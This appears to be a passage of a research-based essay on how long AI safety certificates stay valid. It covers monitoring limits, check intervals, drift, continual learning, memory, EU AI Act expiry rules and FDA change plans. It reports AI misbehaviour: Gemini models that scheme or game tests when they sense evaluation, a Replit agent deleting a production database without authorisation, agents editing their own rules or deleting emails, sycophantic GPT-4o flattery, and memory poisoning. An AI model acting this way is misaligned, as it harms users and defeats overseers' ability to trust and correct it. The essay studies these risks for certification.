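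*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that awareness of the test made models act more safely in some cases and less safely in others. In the unsafe cases, a model might conclude that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. A reader commenting on the paper asks which effect was more common. Without an answer, a certifier can't correct the test results, because the true rate of unsafe behavior could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

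The same comment reports that sabotage became less frequent when the prompts no longer described the model as a powerful agent or its setting as a sandbox, so part of the measured tendency may come from wording that ordinary users would never write. The researchers also saw more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3.1 than in 3.0 or 2.5. A certifier would need to know why. The newer model may be more capable and notice more opportunities, or its training may have left it less well aligned, and only the second would be a change in disposition.

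More realistic tests should help. OpenAI replays real conversations before a release, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, although a replay with simulated tools may still look artificial. The reviewers of the Gemini case suggest examining a model's internal states and using techniques that draw out hidden abilities, neither of which Google DeepMind did.

Testing can also miss dangerous behaviour because nobody measured it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, without authorisation. It also cites METR's tests from 2025, in which agents completed nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. From such results one could predict that agents would often fail on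 long tasks, but not that a failure would destroy a database, because a success rate counts an abandoned task and a deleted database equally as failures. A useful test of disposition would measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions when it gets stuck.

### Two cases with the same record

If testing before release cannot show how a system will behave, a certifier may monitor it in use. Li and colleagues prove a limit on what a monitor can establish from all the inputs, internal states, outputs and logs that the system can access.

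Suppose two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its authorised goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input for both runs and must give the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because only information from outside the record can distinguish the two runs.

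In one example, a coding agent must update service A but can reach it only through an alias. The alias leads to A in one environment and to B in another. If the agent receives the same responses in both, inspecting its logs will not show which service it changed. An authenticated identity for the service would distinguish the two cases.

The same reasoning applies to evaluation awareness. A model that always behaves well and one that does so only when tested can give identical replies throughout an evaluation. A tester who sees only the replies must then give both the same grade. Examining the models' internal workings would give the tester more evidence and might reveal a difference.

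The proof rules out only a verdict that is correct in every case. A certifier claims only that harm is improbable, and may have good grounds for thinking that misleading cases are rare. Li and colleagues also point out that someone has to show, for each deployment, that such a pair of cases can occur. If it can, the certifier has to estimate the probability of the bad case from other evidence, because reading the record more closely will not reduce that probability.

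### Certifying for ever and certifying for a year

The other formal limit concerns future behaviour. Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program, given its description, whether the program will keep a fixed goal forever.

The proof uses a system that pursues its goal while simulating another program, one instruction at a time. If the simulated program halts, the system switches to a different goal; otherwise it keeps its original goal forever. An algorithm that could always predict whether such a system keeps its goal could therefore also predict whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

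This result does not apply to a certificate with an end date. A certifier can find out whether the system in the proof switches goals within a million steps by simulating it for a million steps, because each step is certain to finish and the environment is fixed. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular systems, or procedures that sometimes answer "don't know".

The escape is of limited use because users of a deployed model supply inputs that nobody can list in advance. Simulating the retailer's agent over the next year would require the inputs of next year's customers and fraudsters. A one-year certificate is therefore logically possible, but the certifier still has to forecast the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to verify a system again at the end of each finite period fits this result well.

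### How many steps between checks

Li and colleagues also offer a formula for spacing checks during a long task. They divide the task into steps, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the number of steps between checks can be at most

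L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so an outside check should come at least every 13 steps. The chance that all 13 are correct is then at least 51%, and a fourteenth step would reduce it to 49%. Other values give very different spacings:

| Reliability of each step (p) | Steps allowed, target 0.5 | Steps allowed, target 0.9 | Steps allowed, target 0.99 |
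|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |

A zero means that even one step falls short of the target.

With a target of 0.5, nearly half of the segments may contain an error when they reach the check, so the result depends heavily on the checker. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the checker corrects 99% of errors and never spoils correct work. For a task of 100 steps with eight checks, the chance that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is then at most 3.8%. This bound rises to 33% if the checker corrects 90% of errors, and to 56% if it corrects 80%. The assumption that the checker never spoils correct work is also doubtful. Li and colleagues note that people sometimes make correct AI output wrong, and they cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two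 alone.

A certifier also needs evidence for the value of p. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.95, they would have to see 59 steps in a row without an error. If p is actually 0.93, the chance of 13 correct steps in a row is only 39%. An average over easy and hard steps could also hide a stretch where p is much lower.

The formula suits honest mistakes better than scheming, because a model that behaves well until it reaches an unchecked stretch may have a nearly perfect record in every sample used to estimate p. Spacing alone also does not protect against irreversible actions, since a check at step 13 will not restore a database that the agent deleted at step 6. Li and colleagues therefore require a separate check before any such action.

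Even when checks limit the errors in each segment, the risk of missing at least one grows over the certification period. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct, and a checker who catches 99% of errors reviews the work every 13 steps, the upper bound on the chance of at least one missed error passes 50% after about 1,850 steps. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would reach that point within two days. To keep the bound below 10% for a year at that rate, the checker could miss no more than about eight errors in a million.

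## What changes after the certificate is issued

Most of the forecasts so far have assumed that the system and its surroundings stay much as the certifier found them. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) asked 26 experts, in 25 interviews, why this assumption fails. Fourteen of the experts did technical work in industry, four were assessors and eight were academic researchers. Their answers suggest three causes. A system can change by accident, because its training data had a hidden flaw or because the world has changed. It can change through updates, when developers retrain or extend it. Some systems also change by design, because they learn while people use them.

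The interviews ran from August to November 2022 and ended just as ChatGPT appeared. The experts talked about systems such as image recognisers and sales predictors, few of which could learn continuously. Their worries about systems that keep learning were therefore mostly predictions, some of which researchers have since tested on language-model agents.

Brecker and colleagues identify eight implications for assessors. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, to test for outside events that have not happened yet, and to see what a retrained model has learned. Rare cases may appear only after release, biases that developers removed can return, and a result from one region or company may not hold in another. An assessment's validity depends on the system's inputs as well as the system itself. A system that keeps learning needs checks that keep pace with it.

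One interviewee described a health system that inferred illnesses from how people walk. It did well in testing but later produced odd results for one user. The developers suspected a problem with the device, but the user had a rare illness that altered their gait, and the model had never been exposed to that illness.

Brecker and colleagues advise against fixed validity periods such as three years. They also reject the usual alternative, in which a certificate lasts until the system changes substantially, because an unchanged system can fail when its inputs change. They would instead monitor each system's inputs and environment to set its validity period. This is sensible, but it gives customers no date to plan around. The study reports experts' concerns and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

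### When the world changes and the system does not

A machine-learning model reflects the period its training data came from. It can fail later because it receives unfamiliar inputs, or because familiar inputs no longer predict the same outcomes. In February 2020, a shop that usually had toilet paper would probably have it the next day, but a month later the same sales history was little help in predicting whether it would.

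The grocery delivery company Instacart relied on such histories to predict whether a shop would have an item. According to Vanian's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Instacart's measure of the share of items its shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* describes the measure as how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. The fall therefore reflects empty shelves as well as bad predictions.

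In Vanian's account, the falling measure alerted Instacart's engineers, though Brecker and colleagues suggest that the company noticed too late. The engineers began training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. The measure had recovered to about 85% by June and later passed 90% again. Instacart had not foreseen the change, but it could measure the effect quickly because its shoppers reported whether each item was there.

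The property company Zillow is a less clear example. It bought homes to resell, using an algorithm to help value them, and closed the business in November 2021. Brecker and colleagues blame a model that nobody had adjusted to a changing market, and put the loss at $304 million. Zillow Group (2021) reported that figure as a write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. The homebuying business as a whole lost $422 million before tax in the quarter of the write-down, and the company expected to lose at least another $240 million in the next.

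Zillow's chief executive gave a different reason, that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. His explanation fits the results of a competitor, Opendoor, which also sold too many homes at a loss and a year later wrote down $573 million in a single quarter, according to *One Year Later* (2022). Retraining can fix an outdated model but cannot make a volatile market predictable, so a certifier who treats every such failure as drift will expect too much from updates.

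Models can also lose accuracy without any shock. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They paired each dataset with four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network. They then simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on one year of data and testing the model again after a randomly chosen interval. They measured ageing by the ratio

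E(dT) = error dT days after training / error at the time of training

Vela and colleagues found that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 pairings of a model with a dataset. They had excluded data with abrupt changes, so monitoring the data for a sudden shift would have given no warning. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. In one case, a neural network started to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, although a linear model on the same data stayed accurate. For other models, the typical error stayed reasonable while the worst predictions became much worse.

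Some of these failures occur because a model built from decision trees can hardly predict a value above the highest in its training data. If a share price climbs steadily past that value, the model's predictions will be too low, even without a sudden jump. Flights and shares also make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and the 91% figure does not measure how much worse the models became. But a certifier with several years of records can use the method to see how long a model stays accurate, by training it on an early year and testing it on later ones.

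Clinical models have shown large declines in performance over longer periods. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes models that imitated two companies' methods for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the worst result, a neural network's score fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model lost about nine tenths of its advantage over chance. Because the models were replicas, the result does not show how much the commercial products declined in hospitals that maintained them.

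A clinical model can also lose calibration, meaning that its probabilities become wrong even though it still ranks patients correctly. If a hospital begins to receive sicker patients, for example, 15% of those given a 10% risk might now fall ill. A rule that starts treatment at a predicted risk of 15% would then miss people who need it. A certifier who checks only the ranking would not detect this error.

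### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this harmed them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

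OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small share of real users. Experts also spent time talking to the model. The automated results were generally good and the trial users liked the update. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

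The user trial could not have been an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably score well on it. A certifier who reviews an update therefore needs at least one measure that the developer did not use to train the model.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and concluded by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users before the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the fault reached many people within days but also drew complaints quickly. A hospital system with 200 users could have had a similar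 fault for months before anyone was sure.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A customer with a one-year certificate for "GPT-4o" would have used several configurations under one name, as the retailer does when its supplier replaces the model in month four. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems and test for sycophancy. That should catch a repeat of this fault, but may not catch a new one that nobody has a test for.

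### Learning during use

Developers normally fix a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before they release it. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could make a coding assistant less safe without any attack. Users sometimes object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If the model learns from what satisfies them, it will gradually refuse fewer requests, including those made for illegitimate purposes.

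According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models as of January 2026, but smaller experiments show the effect it describes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding tasks, and found that all of them became less safe. The team also repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and safety declined gradually even though the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A round of additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

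The essay suggests a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its certified state before someone has to evaluate it again. A tester who compares the model only with the previous week's version could miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it is certified and loses a tenth of a percentage point each week. A weekly test of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so no single week's loss would stand out. After a year the refusal rate would be below 94%, and the same test would easily show the drop if the tester compared the model with the certified version.

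### Memory

Many agents keep their weights fixed but store notes from earlier tasks and reread them later. A harmful note is easier to remove than a harmful pattern in the weights, provided someone finds it, but notes can change behaviour a great deal. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and write down the strategies it had learned. When they then asked it to write malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

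Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%. The comparison was between an agent with memories and one without, so some of the earlier drop in refusals may come from filling the prompt with programming advice, regardless of what the advice says.

Their customer-service experiment is closer to the retailer's case. The team ran an agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it after every ten. It stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A certifier who extended the trend from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no problem.

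Memory can cause harm even if the agent learns no such lesson. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one diabetic patient and later includes them in a reply to another.

An agent's violations can increase over time for reasons other than its memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent on 1,867 emails from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, violations rose with or without memory because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the team saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of tasks, then gave the same requests to the agent with each copy and to the same model with no memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only when the model without memory replied safely and the unsafe content matched something in the agent's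 memory.

Measured this way, violations rose with the amount of stored material, both for office assistants and for agents that use tools. Shuffling the tasks suggested that their content mattered more than their sequence. Some requests were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. But a random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. A monitor that checked the agent's retrieved material before each reply caught at least 97% of the violations in new requests.

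Stored preferences can also affect actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes suggesting, for instance, that a user was impatient or careful with money, then set tasks where the preference should not have mattered. The eight models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The team had refined the 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so these are also stress-test results. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that findings on memory do not establish how common the failures are in deployed systems, and that the risk depends on how each system is built.

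### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents can also write their own tools or reorganise how they work. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 cases. In each case, they gave the agent a harmless task for which it might build a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Some of the tools were faulty, while others were sound but the agent left out a check that the new task required. The experiment did not include agents that built a new tool each time, so it cannot show how much of the risk comes from reusing tools.

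In another test, an automatic procedure rearranged an agent's workflow to make it better at programming. The agent now wrote three answers and combined them into one, a change that looked harmless. Its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful.

Agents in real use have reportedly changed or lost their own instructions too. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a report of an agent on the OpenClaw platform that scheduled a nightly job to add new rules to the file that governed its behaviour. Its user noticed two weeks later. In another reported case, an agent that had been told to ask before acting lost that instruction when the software compressed its working memory, and it began deleting its user's emails.

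Sheth and colleagues argue that safety needs a different definition for open-ended systems, which keep producing outputs that are new to the people observing them. They define the estimated risk of a future output A at time t′, as judged at time t, as its expected harm h given what the observer knows at t:

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

Certification fails if one future output has an estimated risk within the limit but a later output exceeds it. Certification therefore has to cover the whole sequence of outputs, not only those produced during testing.

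The formula assesses both outputs using what the observer knows at t, so a certifier who did the calculation could predict the failure and end the certificate before t*. A certifier has more reason to fear a case the formula leaves out, in which an output looks acceptable at signing but turns out to be dangerous, that is, R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε but R_t*(A_t*) > ε. Novelty does not guarantee that this will happen, since a system that only writes increasingly strange music fits the definition. But the definition also requires that people predict the outputs better after seeing more of them, which supports short certification periods.

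A self-modifying agent would break the condition that its configuration stays fixed the first time it modified itself. Its certificate would have to specify a starting version and the changes the agent may make to it. The retailer's agent might be allowed to store delivery preferences but not to edit its own instructions, and the certifier would then have to test how a year of stored preferences could affect its behavior.

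### New tools, users, agents and attackers

A system can become less safe because of what people connect to it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the 371 samples, and 69% when explicitly told to check for danger. These agents became more dangerous because they accepted malicious code, but a fixed model can also become more capable when people give it better tools and prompts.

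As a system gains new users, they put it to new uses. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A flattering reply does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing an essay title. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees also reported that extending a system to a new region often failed, and that developers then had to withdraw the extension.

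Other AI agents are another source of change, because they can adapt to the certified system. Sheth and colleagues point out that individually well-behaved agents can still settle into a harmful pattern together. Suppose customers start using their own agents to request refunds, and those agents learn which wording works. The retailer's agent then receives requests that no person would have written, even though each customer's agent is only carrying out its assigned task. A certifier who tested each agent separately would have no evidence about how the agents behave together.

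An attack that succeeds once can keep affecting an agent through its memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks that plant a false memory through a single tool call or a web page the agent reads, and others that stay dormant until a later session. Closing the route the attacker used does not remove the memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) ran tests that mixed misleading memories with harmless ones and found that static warnings in the prompt gave too little protection.

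Safeguards also face much more effort to defeat them after release than before it. Testers often measure a safeguard by the hours of expert work needed to defeat it, but estimating whether it will last through a certification period also requires an estimate of how much effort people will put in during that period. Suppose experts need 40 hours on average. If 2,000 members of the public each spend an hour a week trying, and are a tenth as effective as experts, they put in the equivalent of 200 expert hours a week. If each hour has the same chance of success, someone will defeat the safeguard after about a day and a half on average. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, the safeguard would have to withstand about 99,000 expert hours on average.

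The calculation assumes that the safeguard stays the same and that attackers do not improve. But developers can repair a weakness once they know about it, and attackers can share methods that work.

### Which changes a certifier can forecast

A certifier can forecast changes that follow a schedule or a steady trend. A supplier may announce when it will replace a model. A hospital knows in advance when it will adopt a new edition of the disease codes, which can disrupt a clinical model overnight even though the patients are the same. Yao, Choi and colleagues, who assembled five datasets that shift over time, suggest that models could learn from past shifts and extrapolate them. A certifier can also test the effects of accumulated memory before release by filling the system's memory with a year of simulated conversations, then applying the fixed requests that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used.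 This would reveal a gradual rise in violations, though a one-off misleading experience might not occur in the simulation.

Abrupt changes can usually be detected but not predicted. Nobody could have predicted when the rush for toilet paper would start or when the refund that misled the service agent would be issued, but both had measurable effects. A certifier can still estimate how much harm such a fault will do before somebody stops it. If the retailer's agent handles a million conversations a month and a fault makes it leak an address in one of every 10,000, it will leak about ten addresses if staff find the fault in three days and 100 if they take a month. Detection is slower when staff learn late whether the system was right, and sometimes the record never shows it. If doctors treat a patient because of a sepsis model's alarm and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm may have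 been false or the treatment may have worked.

Some changes cannot be forecast or reliably detected. A planted memory may do nothing until it causes harm, and a few fraudsters may keep a working trick secret. Monitoring also will not find a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. The certifier can reduce the damage from such changes only by restricting what the system can do, for example by limiting the retailer's agent to the logged-in customer's records.

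## When a certificate lapses, and how it is checked meanwhile

A certifier who cannot foresee every change can still limit how long people rely on the forecast. A certificate can expire on a fixed date or lapse when the system changes, and someone can keep checking the system until then.

### Expiry under the EU AI Act

Under Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts (listed in Annex I of the Act). It can last up to four years for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, can have the certificate repeatedly extended by up to the same period, but each extension requires a reassessment. Certificates under EU medical device law can also last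 up to five years.

These limits don't affect most Annex III systems, because only certificates from notified bodies expire and most of these systems don't need one. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include amendments made in 2026, providers assess their own systems for hiring, education, credit and most other Annex III uses. A hiring tool could therefore stay in use for ten years on its first self-assessment, as long as nobody substantially modifies it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later.

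Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to spell out the Act's requirements, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the rest are still missing when the rules take effect, and the Commission has issued no specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a certificate.

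AI in Annex I products goes through whatever assessment the product law requires. If that assessment involves a notified body, the same body also checks the AI requirements.

The rules for these systems do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A four-year certificate issued on the first date could run until December 2031.

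Some AI systems may never need a certificate. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change. For other systems, the rule gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, since even a redesign that made a system safer could bring it under the Act.

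### What other schemes cover, and for how long

The retailer's customer-service agent isn't used for anything listed in the two annexes, so any certificate for it is voluntary. The retailer could ask its supplier for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks who is responsible for risks, how the company assesses them and whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Because the certificate covers the company's procedures, a certified company can still release an unsafe model. But procedures usually change more slowly than models, so a three-year forecast about them is easier to defend.

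AIUC-1 is closer to what the retailer wants. It is a standard for AI agents and the controls around them, developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents. A certificate lasts a year, and testers re-examine the agent at least every quarter. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in month four, the new model would first be tested in month six, unless the replacement prompts an earlier test.

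Some laws require regular audits without creating a certificate that expires. Brecker and colleagues mention New York City's yearly bias audits of AI tools for employment decisions, which examine a particular tool. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit of a developer's practices can show that the company was following its procedures at the time, but it provides little evidence about a model released a month later.

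Frontier developers also write reports on themselves. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers it sees in its models and how it is controlling them. The report is the company's own judgment and has no formal expiry date, but in practice the next one replaces it.

Developers who follow the EU Code of Practice write a Model Report for each of their most capable models. The report must state the foreseeable circumstances in which its argument for accepting the risk would fail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, events that require an update include serious incidents and near misses, new tools, more computation per task, and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to real use. If the developer makes a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before the change reaches the market.

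For the most capable models on the market, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, the same period covered by the report's general account of planned development. The developer can skip this update if the model has not materially changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. But attackers learn more about an unchanged model every month, and a planned release can slip. The event-based updates still apply, although they depend on the developer noticing the event.

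| Scheme | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex I | One AI system in a regulated product | Up to 5 years |
| AI Act, Annex III | One system, where a notified body is involved | Up to 4 years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Usually 3 years, with yearly audits |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | 1 year, with quarterly tests |
| New York City audits | A tool for employment decisions | 1 year |
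| Illinois audits | A frontier developer | 1 year, from 2028 |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The company's models and safeguards | Until the next report, in 3 to 6 months |
| EU Model Reports | Usually one model | Up to 6 months for the most capable, with exceptions |

The periods are shortest for the systems that change fastest, which makes sense. But developers also write the short-lived documents at the bottom of the table themselves, while the longest-lived certificates require an outside body.

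### Choosing the interval

Suppose violations of a certificate's requirements arise at a rate of λ per month. Each violation lasts until the next recertification, which finds it and corrects it. The probability that the system still complies after t months is e^(−λt). Averaging this over an interval of T months gives the expected share of time in compliance, so the expected share of time in undetected violation is

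1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The table uses an invented rate of 2% a month, because nobody has published a reliable rate for AI systems in general. The last column shows the long-run share if each recertification has only a 50% chance of finding a violation.

| Months between checks | Undetected violation, perfect checks | Undetected violation, checks that miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 6 | 6% | 15% |
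| 12 | 11% | 27% |
| 48 | 36% | 60% |
| 60 | 42% | 66% |

At this rate, a system with a four-year certificate and no checks in between would spend over a third of its time in violation. Quarterly checks that miss half of all violations would leave it in violation for less time than perfect annual checks, which favors frequent, cheap tests. But this holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding a violation that earlier checks missed. Repeating the tests will not find a fault that none of them measures, such as sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's tests measured before the GPT-4o update.

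The certifier also has to consider the cost of checking. For short intervals, the share of time in violation is roughly λT/2. If each check costs K and each month of undetected violation does harm worth C, the total cost per month is about K/T + CλT/2. It is lowest when

T = √(2K / (λC))

If a check costs €50,000 and a month in violation does €100,000 of harm (again, invented figures), the best interval between checks is about seven months. The interval shrinks with the square root of the harm, so it halves when the harm quadruples. When the retailer's agent goes from 10,000 conversations a month to a million, the harm from a given fault grows about a hundredfold, and the best interval falls from seven months to about three weeks. A certifier who set the interval during the trial should therefore revisit it before the national launch, even if the agent hasn't changed.

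A legal maximum of four years can't reflect such differences, though nothing in Article 44 stops a notified body from issuing a shorter certificate.

### Changes approved in advance

An expiry date doesn't protect against changes made to the system while the certificate is still valid. Requiring a new assessment after every significant change would address this, but it would also discourage manufacturers from fixing faults or retraining an outdated model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid some of these reassessments with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

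Take an invented program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the program for them. The process would work as follows:

1. In the description of modifications, the maker lists the planned changes. "Retrain on images from two named scanner models to find more cases" is specific enough to test, while "improve performance over time" is not.
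2. In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the new version. It fixes the pass marks in advance. For example, the new version must find at least 92% of pneumonia cases without raising more false alarms than the old one, on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
3. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together. It also explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control.
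4. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without a new application. A version that fails the tests stays unreleased. A significant change that the plan does not cover still needs its own application.

The authorisation then covers a family of future versions, none of which exists when the FDA signs. The FDA relies on the protocol's tests to reject bad versions, so the tests have to be demanding. A maker can defeat them unintentionally by retraining until a version passes. If a substandard version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images for each.

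The question about combined effects would have been useful to OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. But this kind of plan suits a program with one task and a right answer for each image. Retraining a general-purpose assistant can change its behaviour in ways its developer could not have listed beforehand.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains how a provider would apply the definition of that term. CERRE is a European think tank. Its members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series that includes this paper but are not responsible for its content.

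The provider first checks whether the change was foreseen or planned in the original assessment. If so, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, it is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially changed system is legally a new system, and whoever made the change, even a customer, takes on the provider's duties. Under general EU guidance on product rules, the new provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

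In one of CERRE's examples, a company buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes are probably substantial, because the purpose is different and the new data and features may alter the risks.

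Smaller changes are harder to classify. The company might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist through a settings page the vendor provided. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model, as happens to the retailer's agent in month four. CERRE concludes that whether a change counts depends heavily on what the original assessment anticipated. It suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as they have for medical software.

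Providers therefore have a reason to define the original assessment broadly, because the changes they foresee don't need to be reassessed. Foreseeing that a vendor will replace a model is much easier than showing that the replacement will be safe. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts only changes that the provider has determined in advance and documented. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A certifier could also apply the FDA's approach to other foreseen changes, accepting only those that come with a test and a pass mark.

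CERRE also describes a hospital in which no single change is substantial but the combined system becomes less safe. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. A "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, so the other two programs may receive inputs outside the range their makers validated. The alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm program. Each program's certificate remains in force, but none covers the three programs together.

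The definition also requires a change to the AI system, so it does not cover failures that start outside the system, such as one caused by the fraudsters' message. For those failures, the certifier needs information from the system in use.

Most general-purpose assistants were never assessed for a particular high-risk purpose, so there is no original assessment to compare a change with. CERRE points out that an agent with tools might start doing high-risk work without anyone having decided to use it for that purpose.

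### Detecting a rare fault

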